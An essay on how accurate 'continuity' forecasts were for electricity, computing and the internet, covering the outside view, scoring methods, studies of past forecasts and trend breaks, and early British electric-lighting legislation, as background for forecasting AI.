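# The track record of continuity forecasts for electricity, computing and the internet

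## What is a continuity forecast, and how can its record be scored?

A continuity forecast is a forecast that a new technology will follow patterns familiar from earlier ones, and a discontinuity forecast is a forecast that it will break them. People made both kinds about electricity, computing and the internet, and now make both about artificial intelligence. In *A New Industrial Revolution?*, an article in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, Kishtainy (2025) accepts that AI may transform the economy as much as steam or electricity did, but cites the history of those technologies as a reason to expect the full effect to take time. Others expect advanced AI, meaning AI able to do most of the mental work that people do for pay, including AI research, to break with the past. How much history counts against them depends on how accurate continuity forecasts were for earlier technologies,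 which is hard to establish.

In 1946 Sir Charles Darwin, grandson of the naturalist, ran Britain's National Physical Laboratory, where researchers were working on early computers. He wrote that it was "very possible" that "one machine would suffice" for all the problems the whole country would bring to it. This sentence made two forecasts, one about how quickly computers would spread and one about what they would be used for, and the two should be scored separately. The first held up fairly well for five years. Around 1951, as Lord Bowden later recalled, the Cambridge mathematician Douglas Hartree could still count only three digital computers under construction in Britain, and thought that nobody would ever need another, so Darwin was out by about two machines. The second forecast was badly wrong, because Darwin pictured a machine for working through problems that people sent in to a laboratory,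 which left out later uses such as payroll and email.

### Four claims under one name

"Continuity" covers at least four claims, and a forecaster can make any of them without the others.

- The same-problem claim: the technology's problems are old ones under new names, so existing concepts and rules will do. Example: fraud by email is fraud, and needs no statute of its own.
- The same-use claim: the technology will mainly do a job that something else already does. Example: Darwin's computer, which would do the nation's sums.
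- The same-trend claim: growth, demand or performance will stay on its past path. Example: electricity demand has doubled every ten years, so it will double in the next ten.
- The same-pace claim: the technology will take about as long to spread and pay off as earlier ones did. Example: Kishtainy on AI.

A same-trend claim can predict large change, even though "continuity" sounds like "not much will happen". A quantity that doubles every two years grows by a factor of 2^(t/2) in t years, which is 32 after ten years and about 1,000 after twenty. A quantity that grows 2 percent a year is up by roughly half after twenty. Extending either trend is a continuity forecast. A 1967 forecast, in a set compiled for Open Philanthropy, a US grant-making foundation, had installed power in the European Economic Community growing a hundredfold between 1970 and 2000, from 3,700 megawatts to 370,000, or about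 17 percent a year. Anyone who thought capacity was already growing at that rate could have reached the same figure by assuming that the rate would not change. Someone who expected growth to stall would have been predicting a trend break, a lasting departure of a measured quantity from its earlier path. A slowdown counts against a same-trend claim just as much as a take-off does.

### Why these technologies

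Electricity, computing and the internet are obvious test cases because economists often class all three as general-purpose technologies. In a paper they circulated in 1992 and published in 1995, Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg defined such a technology by three criteria: most of the economy uses it, it keeps improving for decades, and it prompts further inventions in the fields that use it. The third criterion is the distinctive one. In their example, the electric motor cut factories' energy costs and also let engineers invent more efficient factory layouts. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) still use much the same criteria in the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, and judge that AI appears to meet all three.

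Some economic historians doubt that the concept of a general purpose technology describes anything real. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, worried that the idea "may be getting out of hand" as their colleagues proposed lists that included the waterwheel, lasers and the factory system. History may not be long enough to contain that many separate revolutions. Alexander Field objected in 2011 that a technology's generality differs from its importance: the cotton gin had a single purpose but arguably large effects, while the felt-tipped pen has many uses but changed very little. Ristuccia and Solomou (2014), in *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?*, compared manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan and found no generalized productivity boost as electric power spread.

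*General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, by Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, answers most of this. It requires that a general-purpose technology have no close substitutes, which rules out the pen. It also defines these technologies by their characteristics rather than by their effect on national productivity, so the lack of a productivity boost does not disqualify electricity. This seems good enough to justify keeping the term, but under this definition, calling AI a general-purpose technology implies nothing in particular about how fast economies will grow.

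In the same review, Bekar and colleagues say that the computer was clearly not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one by 1990, with no sharp line in between. They also mention hydrogen fuel cells, which have much of the potential but have never become efficient enough to spread. So economists identify general-purpose technologies in hindsight. Anyone who forecast a hydrogen revolution made a discontinuity forecast that has so far failed, but a study of general-purpose technologies will never count it. A record built on electricity, computing and the internet is therefore biased against continuity forecasts, because it includes only technologies that turned out to be enormous.

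### The outside view

The standard method for forecasting from past cases comes from *Intuitive Prediction*, by the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977). They distinguished singular information, which concerns the case at hand, from distributional information, which concerns similar cases. For a new novel, the singular information includes its author, style and plot, and the distributional information is how novels of that sort usually sell. People rely mainly on singular information even when they have little of it, which Kahneman and Tversky considered perhaps the major error of intuitive prediction. Forecasters now use "the inside view" to mean reasoning from the details of the case, and "the outside view" to mean reasoning from the results of similar cases.

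Kahneman had seen the error first-hand on a team that was writing a school curriculum on decision-making in Israel in 1976. After about a year, he asked everyone to write down how long the work would take, and the guesses centred on about two years. A colleague who knew of comparable teams then conceded that those that finished at all had needed seven years or more. The team finished eight years later. In McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman calls the outside view's accuracy in this case a fluke that should not count as evidence for the method, which has to be justified on more general grounds.

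The procedure in the 1977 report has five steps. The forecaster

1. picks a reference class, the set of past cases with which to compare the new one;
2. works out how outcomes varied across that class, including the average;
3. makes an intuitive estimate for the new case;
4. judges how well such intuitions predict outcomes in this field;
5. moves the estimate towards the class average, and moves it further the worse the intuitions are.

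A simple way to write the last step is

corrected estimate = class average + r × (intuitive estimate − class average)

where r runs from 0, for worthless intuition, to 1, for perfect intuition. Suppose, with invented numbers, that earlier technologies had an average adoption lag of 30 years, the adoption lag being the time between first practical use and wide use. A forecaster's hunch for the new technology is 10 years, and r is 0.3. The corrected estimate is 30 + 0.3 × (10 − 30), or 24 years. Some of the expected break survives the correction, though most of it goes.

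This is quite practical for trams. *From Nobel Prize to project management* describes the method's first use in project management, in planning a tram line in Edinburgh, and compares the costs of transport projects over seventy years. Kahneman and Tversky were much less hopeful about new technologies. Their examples of problems with little or no distributional data were the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000 and the date of a cure for leukemia. They wrote that long-term forecasts always lack directly relevant distributional data, and admitted that nobody had yet evaluated their procedure systematically.

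The reference class problem also arises, because every case belongs to many classes, and the base rate, meaning how often an outcome occurred in the class, differs between them. Kahneman and Tversky noted this in their own example, where a forecaster can compare a book with others by the same author, on the same topic, or of the same general type. The broadest class has the most data, but its members may have too little in common, while the author's few earlier books may never have sold in the range that the new one will reach. In 1946 a computer could be classed as a large scientific instrument, of which a country needs only a handful, or as a machine for processing figures, which offices bought in great numbers. Darwin ran a national laboratory, so the scientific instrument was perhaps the natural comparison for him, and nothing in the five steps would have led him to prefer the office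 machine. Kahneman promises a ballpark figure only "if the reference class is properly chosen", and choosing it is most of the difficulty with a new technology.

Changing the units can make different technologies a little easier to compare. Kahneman and Tversky noticed that development projects in different technologies are hard to compare by cost and easier to compare by percentage over budget. Similarly, adoption lags in years allow a comparison between dynamos and websites that sales figures would not.

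The record has only three cases, whatever units are used to score it. If some kind of continuity forecast fails half the time in general, it would still fail for all three of electricity, computing and the internet with probability 1/8 if the cases were independent. They aren't independent, because, as Bekar and colleagues note, electricity helped to make the electronic computer possible, and the computer made the internet possible.

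### What makes an old forecast scorable

A forecast can be fully scored if it has a date, a quantity or clear event, a stated confidence, and a baseline to compare it against. Open Philanthropy looked into the track record of forecasts made ten or more years ahead and found that few met these conditions.

Forecasts are easier to score when they give dates and quantities. A 1980 forecast had world population rising from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The true figure was about 6.1 billion, so the forecast was roughly 4 percent too high. It is harder to judge whether the internet fulfilled a 1964 forecast that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Wide access could mean thousands of people, or millions, or billions, and as Open Philanthropy points out, the forecast comes true in a different decade on each reading. Even a precise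 forecast can be hard to check. One from 1967 put the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000 at about 232 million, but the two sources available for checking it disagreed substantially, and one of them counted only people aged 15 and over.

The same hit rate can be good or bad depending on how confident the forecaster was. Suppose half of a forecaster's predictions come true. If the forecaster gave each one a probability of 50 percent, the probabilities matched events exactly, but if each had 90 percent, the forecaster was far too confident. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. In this example, the forecaster scores 0.25 with probabilities of 50 percent and (0.1² + 0.9²)/2, or 0.41, with probabilities of 90 percent. Most old long-range forecasts can't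 be scored this way because, like Darwin's "very possible", they give no numerical probability.

The baseline keeps easy forecasts from earning credit. It is usually something naive, such as a straight line through past data. But extending that line is itself a forecast that the trend will continue, so a forecaster who expects the same can hardly beat it, and one who expects a break can beat it only if a break comes. The fairest comparison is probably between rivals who answered the same question for the same date, where such pairs exist.

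Strict rules would exclude nearly everything said about electricity in the 1880s or computers in the 1940s. Open Philanthropy sensibly relaxes them in one way, by counting a vague forecast if every reasonable reading of it leads to the same verdict. Darwin's forecast about use fails on any reading. His forecast about pace should stay unscored because it has no date, and the verdict depends on whether one checks in 1951 or in 1990. A few researchers have scored large sets of old forecasts anyway, though their work has some of these faults.

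### Famous bad predictions

Most people know this record from lists of blunders. A typical example is USENIX's conference slide *Who said that?* It has Thomas Watson of IBM seeing a world market for "maybe five computers", Ken Olsen of Digital Equipment finding no reason for anyone to want a computer at home, Bill Gates content with 640K of memory, H. M. Warner asking who wants to hear actors talk, and a patent commissioner announcing that everything has been invented. All five supposedly doubted something new and turned out wrong. The slide includes nobody who doubted something new and was right, or who promised a revolution that never came, so a reader cannot tell from it how often doubters are wrong. Open Philanthropy makes the same complaint about both sides of the argument over long-range forecasting, since believers list the prescient forecasts and sceptics list the badly wrong ones.

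Some of the famous bad predictions are also fake. Kevin Maney, a USA Today journalist who wrote a biography of Watson, checked about half a dozen of the technology industry's favourite quotes and found that only one was real, according to the blog post *a fine job of debunking bogus quotes* (2005). In *Our Daily Bleg*, Shapiro, the editor of the *Yale Book of Quotations*, thinks the lines attributed to Watson and Gates were both invented later.

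The Watson remark is usually dated to 1943, but Maney could find no speech, document or article from that time containing it. In May 1965 the German magazine Der Spiegel reported that Watson had put American demand at five machines at most, but dated this estimate to the early 1950s. The earliest source Shapiro found for the "world market" wording was *Facts and Fallacies*, a 1981 book of mistaken predictions. A 1985 San Diego newspaper column dated the remark to 1958, and in 1986 someone on the online discussion network Usenet was using it as a signature, with the date 1943.

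At IBM's stockholders' meeting on April 28, 1953, Thomas Watson Jr., the elder Watson's son and by then the company's president, spoke about a single model, the IBM 701, which rented for between $12,000 and $18,000 a month. IBM had taken a paper plan of the machine to some 20 organisations, expecting five orders, and "came home with orders for 18". (In his autobiography, Watson Jr. gave slightly different numbers, eleven firm takers and ten more prospects.) IBM's explanation, which Shapiro quotes, is that the famous remark is a misunderstanding of this speech. The documented forecast is much easier to score than the legend because it predicted a specific number of orders from one sales trip. By the end of that trip, IBM knew the forecast was too low by a factor of more than three. But it covered only one expensive machine and a short list of customers, not world demand.

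The legend is still close to what some experts thought. Howard Aiken, who built early computers at Harvard, said in 1952 that people had originally expected half a dozen large machines in research laboratories to meet all the country's needs. In 1963, Business Week put the prevailing opinion of 1950 at eight or ten machines, according to History of Computer Communications' *The Entrance of IBM*. Both are recollections, and Business Week's was published after the size of the market had become clear. The computer engineer Gordon Bell has pointed out that if Watson really had forecast five computers in 1943, he would have been right for about ten years.

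## What do systematic studies of past forecasts and trend breaks show?

Measuring how often forecasters were right requires scoring a large collection of old forecasts, not just the famous blunders. Wise (1976) did this in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* for predictions that Americans made about new technology and its effects. Armstrong (1980) reports in *The Seer-Sucker Theory* that there were 1,556 predictions. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true.

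Wise also compared predictions that the status quo would continue with predictions of change, and found no significant difference in accuracy. This is the closest any of the studies comes to a direct test of continuity against discontinuity forecasts, but it may not have been a fair one. People seldom publish a prediction that something will stay the same unless somebody else has said that it won't, so the published status quo predictions probably concerned doubtful cases and mostly left out the safe ones. "Status quo" is also narrower than "continuity", since a forecaster who extended a steep trend would presumably have counted as predicting change.

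Predictions about a technology's effects did significantly worse than predictions about the technology itself. Darwin's 1946 forecast fits this pattern, since it was much less accurate about what computers would do than about how many Britain would soon have. Same-use and same-problem claims are largely about effects, as are most promises of a social revolution, so both are harder to get right.

Wise found that the accuracy of predictions was at best weakly related to the forecaster's general technical expertise and unrelated to expertise in the particular field. Armstrong, however, interprets the same study as showing that people in the field were slightly more accurate.

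### The hundred innovations of 1967

In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations they thought "very likely" in the last third of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each forecast from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). About 45 percent passed, with an average rating of 2 or better, according to a summary by Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote Open Philanthropy's study of long-range forecasts. "Pervasive business use of computers" was among the best rated. Two forecasts of human hibernation, one for hours or days and one for months, were among the worst.

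Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields. About 80 percent were right in computers and communication, compared with less than about half in each of the other fields. Albright's explanation is that the technologies behind computing and communication were already on sustained trends in 1967, with capabilities rising and costs falling. Gordon Moore had published his forecast about the number of components on a chip two years earlier. Cheaper components also made it cheaper to experiment, which drew in more people and kept the trends going.

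Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, considers the same forecasts and thinks Kahn's institute went wrong by projecting the past pace of change. Anyone who did this in 1966 for materials, transport, drugs and ways of living would have expected far more change than happened. On this reading, many of the failures were continuity forecasts, which assumed that trends would continue when they in fact slowed down, although mining the oceans sounds like a forecast of a break.

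Kay adds that the same method would have predicted too little in electronics. This can be consistent with Albright's 80 percent, because the panel was judging whether an innovation arrived. "Pervasive business use of computers" counts as correct however far computers spread beyond business, so a forecaster could score well on computing and still badly underestimate it.

Kahn and Wiener were also much too confident. They wrote that they would "probably agree with about 90-95 per cent" of the estimates that these innovations would arrive by 2000. Muehlhauser rejects the charitable reading that they meant something weaker, because the book also gives 25 "less likely" possibilities even odds, give or take a factor of five. That range allows probabilities of up to 83 percent, so the first hundred must have been above that. If they gave each of the hundred a 90 percent chance, then with 45 percent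 coming true, their Brier score would be 0.45 × 0.1² + 0.55 × 0.9², or 0.45 (lower is better). Answering "50 percent" to every item would have scored 0.25.

### Schnaars's advice

Steven Schnaars examined forecasts of growth markets in *Megamistakes* (1989). Only about 20 percent of them proved accurate, according to *Flawed Forecasts*, a review of the book in The Christian Science Monitor. His final advice to businesses, given before the World Wide Web existed, was "Assume that the Future Will Be Similar to the Present".

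The evidence behind the advice was good. In 1969 a study for AT&T expected 3 million picture telephones in the United States by 1985, bringing in $5 billion, but customers were put off by the price and kept to voice calls. Fax machines eventually succeeded, but more slowly than expected. In the late 1960s, when businesses used only about 4,000 of them for correspondence, an executive expected sales of 500,000 within a few years. In 1987 sales had still reached only nearly 300,000. *Quote dump for Megamistakes* includes the book's passages on both cases and on videotex, an early system for looking up information and banking from home. Schnaars thought most consumers had no strong desire to handle their bank accounts electronically or search databases in their spare time. That was a fair reading of the American videotex market in the 1980s, but both activities later became common on the web.

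Naik (2014), in *How relevant are the lessons from Megamistakes*, points out that several forecasts that *Megamistakes* counted as failures have since come true, roughly as predicted. Smartphones do the job of the picture telephone, and browsers do the job of videotex. The forecasts were mainly wrong about timing. Being twenty years early is ruinous for a company deciding what to build, but it matters much less to someone describing the long-run future. For picture telephones, predicting that change would continue at the same pace would have been more accurate than the enthusiasts' forecasts, but predicting that nobody would ever want them would have been less accurate.

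Schnaars noticed that computing was the only industry in the book where dazzling predictions had consistently come true. Schnaars's explanation, which is close to Albright's, is that how fast a field changes matters less for forecasting than whether it keeps changing in the same direction. But Schnaars didn't pursue the point further. Naik finds this a curious omission, because a trend that keeps growing exponentially will eventually dominate all the slower ones.

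Hit rates give every forecast the same weight, whether it is about picture telephones or computers. If four growth forecasts in five fail, a person who bets against all of them is right four times in five. Schnaars's rule is excellent by that count, but the forecasts it gets wrong may include the computer.

### Larger samples

The next two studies come from the same American consulting firm. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye and colleagues (2013) tested nine attributes of a forecast and found that only two significantly influenced accuracy. Forecasts were more accurate when they used quantitative rather than qualitative methods and when they covered shorter horizons. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best for predicting when. Forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late, so adding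 ten years to every forecast would not correct the errors. Forecasts about computers and robots again did better than the rest, but the researchers could not explain why from their data.

Open Philanthropy then paid the firm to repeat the exercise on forecasts made ten or more years ahead. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, collected 761 assessable forecasts from 16 documents, including *The Year 2000*, and could check 435 of them. Mullins excluded 12 extreme misses before the statistical analysis, leaving 423. A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date, or within the range of dates if the forecast gave one. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. About 36 percent of the forecasts succeeded, compared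 with an estimated 21 percent for random guesses.

| Method | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend analysis | 38 | 40 | 49% |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 15 | 21 | 42% |
| Models | 41 | 66 | 38% |
| Gaming and scenarios | 40 | 88 | 31% |
| Expert sourcing | 10 | 48 | 17% |

(Two further methods had fewer than ten forecasts each.)

The table compares documents and subjects as much as methods, so it doesn't by itself show that same-trend claims are more reliable than expert opinion. Almost all the expert forecasts came from a single RAND Corporation report of 1964. That report was odd in that it predicted soldiers would have a "lightweight, rocket-type personnel armament" by 1984, although the bazooka had appeared about forty years before that date. The quantitative trend forecasts came from three documents, on space technology, agriculture and the growth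 of cities.

Mullins's test doesn't support the main finding that every method beats an uninformed guess. Mullins assumed that each method was at least as good as guessing and checked whether its results were bad enough to reject that assumption. None were, but this doesn't show that the methods are better than guessing, and expert sourcing scored below the guessers.

The scoring rule also helps explain why longer forecasts did no worse than shorter ones. Success rates were 34 percent at ten years and 37 percent beyond twenty, but the allowed error grows with the horizon. A thirty-year forecast could be off by nine years and still count as a success, while a ten-year forecast could be off by only three.

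Extrapolation can also go wrong because the forecaster mismeasures the current trend. In 2001 the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who relies heavily on exponential growth, wrote that people were gaining almost half a year of lifespan every year, and would gain more than a year every year within a decade. By Luu's account in *Futurist predictions*, the true figure at the time was about 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States. Luu also scored a list of Kurzweil's predictions and found 7 percent of them correct. Peter Diamandis had credited the same list with 86 percent, so the choice of scorer matters a lot.

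Bryan Caplan has the only perfect score in Luu's collection. He makes very conservative predictions and mostly takes the other side of other people's bad bets. His record gives some support to continuity forecasting, but Luu included him as someone already known for a decent record, and Caplan chose which bets to take.

### Why the scores teach less than they seem to

In Open Philanthropy's study, Muehlhauser concluded that it was hard to learn much from past long-range forecasting exercises. One reason, besides vague wording and missing probabilities, is that the forecasters often had little incentive to be accurate. As far as he could tell, nobody involved in even the most prominent exercises ever checked the results. Forecasters also rarely competed on the same questions, so a higher score may only reflect easier questions. Unless an experiment randomly assigns methods to forecasters,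 it is hard to tell whether a method made the forecasts accurate or was just popular in a predictable field.

Open Philanthropy commissioned the Mullins study but advises against drawing major conclusions from it. One of its objections is that the study treats every forecast as a claim that something will first happen in about a certain year. This suits "a cure will arrive by 1990" but fits continuity forecasts poorly. For example, one forecast in the sample was that most of the world's people would still be Asian in 2000. Since this was already true, the forecast had no year of first occurrence, and the researchers had to add a special rule for such cases. Muehlhauser was also unconvinced by the 21 percent that the study assigned to random guessing.

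Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, studied a narrower set of forecasts, made in the 1990s, about the military technology that would appear by 2020. This makes the questions more comparable, but war planners' expectations about missiles and unmanned vehicles are a poor guide to how fast offices or households will adopt a technology. Muehlhauser counts this study among those with many of the same problems.

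The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems in a long-running project on expert political judgment. Experts gave probabilities for questions with fixed, mutually exclusive answers, looking up to 25 years ahead, so Tetlock knew in advance how well random guessing would do. Muehlhauser found that the experts' accuracy declined towards chance, but by less than people suggest when they cite the project as showing that it falls to chance after five years. When Tetlock's book came out in 2005, only a few of the ten-year questions and none of the 25-year ones had come due, and "long-term" mostly meant three to five years. Tetlock and colleagues published further evidence on the long-range questions in 2023. But the questions were about subjects such as parliamentary majorities, defence budgets and which states would deploy nuclear weapons, so accuracy on them may not carry over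 to forecasting the spread of a new technology.

### Counting the breaks themselves

It is also possible to leave the forecasters out and ask how often technological trends broke. AI Impacts, a research group, has made the largest attempt, which it describes in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) and updated in 2020. It measures a jump by how many years early the progress arrived:

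jump in years = (new value − last value) / past progress per year − years since the last value

Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by 2 a year, and has now reached 800. At the old rate, that 200-unit rise would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the jump is 95 years. If the old trend had been growing by a steady percentage, the jump is measured against exponential growth instead. AI Impacts calls a jump "large" if it is at least 100 years, and "robust" if the researchers judged that the new value was clearly outside any plausible continuation of the old trend.

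The project covered 38 trends, or 37 in the opening of Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, and found ten events that produced large, robust jumps:

- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the steamship *Great Eastern*
- the first transatlantic telegraph cable
- the second transatlantic telegraph cable
- the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic
- the George Washington Bridge
- the Paris Gun, which shelled Paris from 75 miles away in the First World War
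- nuclear weapons
- the intercontinental ballistic missile
- a ceramic superconductor that worked at over 90 kelvin

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, contained at least one of these jumps.

Some of these events mattered a great deal and some hardly at all. The *Great Eastern* was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, but it never filled its cargo holds and ran at a loss for years. By many measures, nobody built a bigger ship for about forty years. This jump was not a trend break, because it did not last. The printing press produced no robust jump in AI Impacts' data, although the doubling time of European book production fell from 104 years to 43 soon after it arrived. Changes in the rate of growth are a better guide to lasting breaks than jumps are. Grace counted 15 trends with a relatively sharp change in growth rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided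 with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that somebody should check.

The choice of measure matters just as much, and whether the internet was a break can't be settled without specifying one. The first Atlantic cable, in 1858, put the speed of a short message about 2,000 years ahead of its trend. But it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message longer than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. Measured by how much information a link can carry and how far, telecommunications never jumped even ten years ahead of its trend between 1840 and 2015, a period that includes the telegraph, the telephone and most of the internet's history.

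How far a ship was ahead of the trend also depends on the shape of the curve fitted to the earlier data. If warship size had been growing exponentially, the *Great Eastern* was some 400 years early. A hyperbola, which accelerates towards infinity at a fixed date, fits the warship data better, and on that curve the ship was 11 or 13 years early.

Measuring jumps in years of earlier progress also makes them much harder to find in fast-moving fields. Before 1945, explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half the strength of TNT to twice its strength, so almost any big improvement would count as centuries of progress. If a measure doubles every two years, a ten-year jump requires a sudden 32-fold improvement, and a hundred-year jump requires a factor of 2^50, or about a million billion. AI Impacts found no jump of even ten years in the rating of the best chess programs between 1984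 and 2018. That is evidence that a steep trend held, but a chess program could have improved a great deal in a single year without being counted.

### Which base rates can the counts supply?

AI Impacts chose most of its trends because someone suspected they contained a jump, and it had offered a bounty for suggestions. It therefore treats its figures as a loose upper bound on how common large jumps are in similar trends. Even in this sample, large jumps occurred at a rate of only about 0.1 percent per trend per year, or roughly 1 percent per decade.

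A forecaster later tried to avoid this selection bias by reviewing 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, mostly by reading their entries. The forecaster judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one, and 18 probably had none. Twelve of the 50, or 24 percent, had a big discontinuity. The forecaster guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would leave 4 in 50, or 8 percent.

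The list is closer to a random sample, but the method has its own problems. One person who was already interested in discontinuities made all the judgments. The entries also range from single technologies, such as the condom, to whole families, such as robotics. A broad family could easily contain a jump even if jumps are rare, so a figure for families overstates the rate for single technologies. Finally, the 8 percent depends on a guess of one third.

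A critic of both projects objected to sorting technologies this way at all. With enough archives and hindsight, the critic argued, almost any development looks continuous on some graph, but the people it affects may not have had that graph. Shipbuilding may have progressed gradually for shipbuilders and still have come as a shock to Tokugawa Japan. This is a good objection to using smooth curves to argue that nobody will be surprised. It is weaker against using the counts only to estimate how often a named measure departs from its trend.

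For that purpose, a usable starting estimate is that roughly a tenth to a third of technologies have a century-sized jump at some point in their history, though the upper end is probably too high. This range applies to measures of performance such as speed, size and strength. It gives no base rate for breaks in electricity demand, labour productivity or the time a new machine takes to be adopted, because AI Impacts studied none of these. It also isn't the failure rate of claims that a trend will continue, because a trend can also fail by slowing down, as Kahn and Wiener's did, and the project looked only for progress that came early.

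The scored forecasts give a different and cruder measure, the share that came true. In most of these studies it was between a fifth and a half, though Luu scored Kurzweil at only 7 percent. In Albright's sample, forecasts about computers and communication did much better, at about 80 percent. Only Wise compared status quo forecasts with forecasts of change, finding that they did about equally well, and that comparison covers a period that ended before the electronic computer. None of these studies scored same-problem claims, so the evidence on those has to come from the history of each technology.

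## How did continuity forecasts fare for electricity?

In the late 1870s most experts expected electric light to stay in streets, railway stations and lighthouses. The arc lamp, which made light by passing a current between two carbon rods, was too bright, harsh and noisy for ordinary rooms, which gas companies lit at a profit. To compete indoors, electricians had to "subdivide" the light, which meant running many small lamps off one supply at a reasonable cost. William Preece, one of England's most eminent electricians, worked through the mathematics in a lecture in February 1879 and called the idea "an absolute ignis fatuus", or will-o'-the-wisp. The physicist John Tyndall was less sure, and had said a month earlier that he would rather see the problem in Thomas Edison's hands than in his own.

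Preece's pessimism was reasonable for the lamps of the time. A lamp that uses power P at voltage V draws a current of P/V, and supply wires with resistance R then waste some power as heat:

loss = (P/V)² × R

The experimental incandescent lamps of the 1870s, in which a current heated a piece of carbon until it glowed, had a low resistance. They therefore ran at a low voltage and drew a large current, so limiting the power lost in the wires took enormous amounts of copper. Preece's physics was right for these lamps, but he didn't allow for a new design. Edison made a lamp with a hair-thin carbon filament, which had enough resistance to run at 110 volts. George Barker, a professor of physics at the University of Pennsylvania, later calculated that a district needing $100,000 of copper for Edison's lamps would have needed about $200 million for one of the earlier designs.

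### What Parliament heard in 1879

The House of Commons set up a committee on electric lighting in the spring of 1879. In passages of its report that Lord Sudeley read to the House of Lords three years later, the committee wanted Parliament, once there was a demand, to grant "all reasonable powers for the full development of electricity" for power as well as light. These passages are much friendlier than a popular quotation, in which at least the date is wrong, that has a parliamentary committee of 1878 calling Edison's ideas good enough for "our transatlantic friends" but unworthy of practical or scientific men.

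MPs wanted an inquiry largely because of their experience with gas. According to Hansard, the record of Parliament's debates, Henry Raikes told the Commons that some 34 bills before it dealt with electric or other improved lighting. Parliament had passed several hundred gas acts since 1810 on no consistent principle, and Raikes wanted to avoid "the same chaos". According to Hansard's *Lighting by Electricity*, the committee's terms of reference concerned who should supply electric light and on what conditions. The main candidates were town councils and gas companies.

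The gas companies wanted the right to supply electric light themselves, but the committee turned them down. It found that they had "no special claims" to distribute the new light, because making gas was quite unlike generating electricity. It also thought that electric light "might have a slow development" if gas companies supplied it. Hansard records that by July, gas companies had to leave electric lighting out of their parliamentary bills.

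Sir William Thomson, the physicist who later became Lord Kelvin, gave the committee the most striking evidence. He said that a copper wire half an inch thick could carry 21,000 horsepower for 300 miles at 80,000 volts, according to *Electrical Transmission And Storage Part 2*. He was forecasting a break, since nobody had yet sent useful power anywhere near that far. The formula above shows why the voltage had to be so high. With modern figures for copper, one wire of that size would waste roughly a sixth of the power at 80,000 volts. At 2,000 volts, which the French engineer Marcel Deprez used in experiments a few years later, the current would have to be 40 times as large and the loss would be 1,600 times as large, far more than the power available.

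On 13 June 1879, the House of Commons ordered the printing of its *Report from the Select Committee on Lighting by Electricity*. Edison's carbon-filament lamp first worked properly on 21 October, when it burned for more than forty hours, so every witness had judged Edison's promised lamp before he had one that worked properly. In the *Letter from Lyon Playfair to Thomas Alva Edison, October 27th, 1879*, the committee's chairman, about to sail home to England, asked whether Edison was ready to show the light.

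By the end of the year Edison had hundreds of lamps burning at Menlo Park in New Jersey, and more than 3,000 people went to see them on New Year's Eve. Some experts still didn't believe it. The Engineer's *January 1880 Edison's electric light* describes the magazine's scornful response to the news, under the headline "Mr Edison's latest electric light". But the lamps had already disproved the claim that nobody could subdivide the light, and in September 1882 Edison opened a central station that sold current to customers in New York's financial district.

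### The Electric Lighting Act of 1882

Parliament legislated for electricity in August 1882 and took most of its ideas from older utilities. Gas and water companies had become monopolies that, in the government's view, often gave poor quality at a high price. According to Hansard, Lord Sudeley, who introduced the bill in the Lords, wanted to stop this happening again. The bill let a town buy out a private electricity company after a fixed number of years. The precedent was the Tramways Act, which set a term of 21 years, and Sudeley also compared the bill's term with that of a patent, which lasted 14 years. The town would pay for the plant as it stood, but not for goodwill or future profits.

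Parliament lengthened the term twice. The government first proposed seven years, as a speaker recalled in Hansard in 1886, and a Commons committee raised this to 15 as a compromise with the companies. The Lords then raised it to 21, which, according to Hansard, they understood "would meet all the objections" of the companies. Hansard also records that when the bill returned to the Commons, one MP worried that the six extra years would create monopolies like those in gas.

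Several lords thought the terms were wrong for such a young technology. Lord Emly expected that a company would only just be starting to make money when the town could take it over. The Earl of Crawford said a machine lost half its resale value within three weeks of installation, and Earl Cairns thought towns would pay little more than the price of scrap metal. Lord Salisbury complained that the companies would bear all the risks while the public took the profits. Lord Kimberley defended the terms, citing the tramways as a precedent and pointing out that Parliament could change the terms later. The Lord Chancellor said the companies were satisfied and that one of them planned to make as many as 95 applications.

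This forecast was very wrong. In November 1884 nobody was supplying electricity under the Act, and Lord Herschell later said that electric light was used more in the South Sea Islands than in Britain. In 1888 Parliament doubled the term to 42 years, and many new supply companies promptly raised money on the stock exchange.

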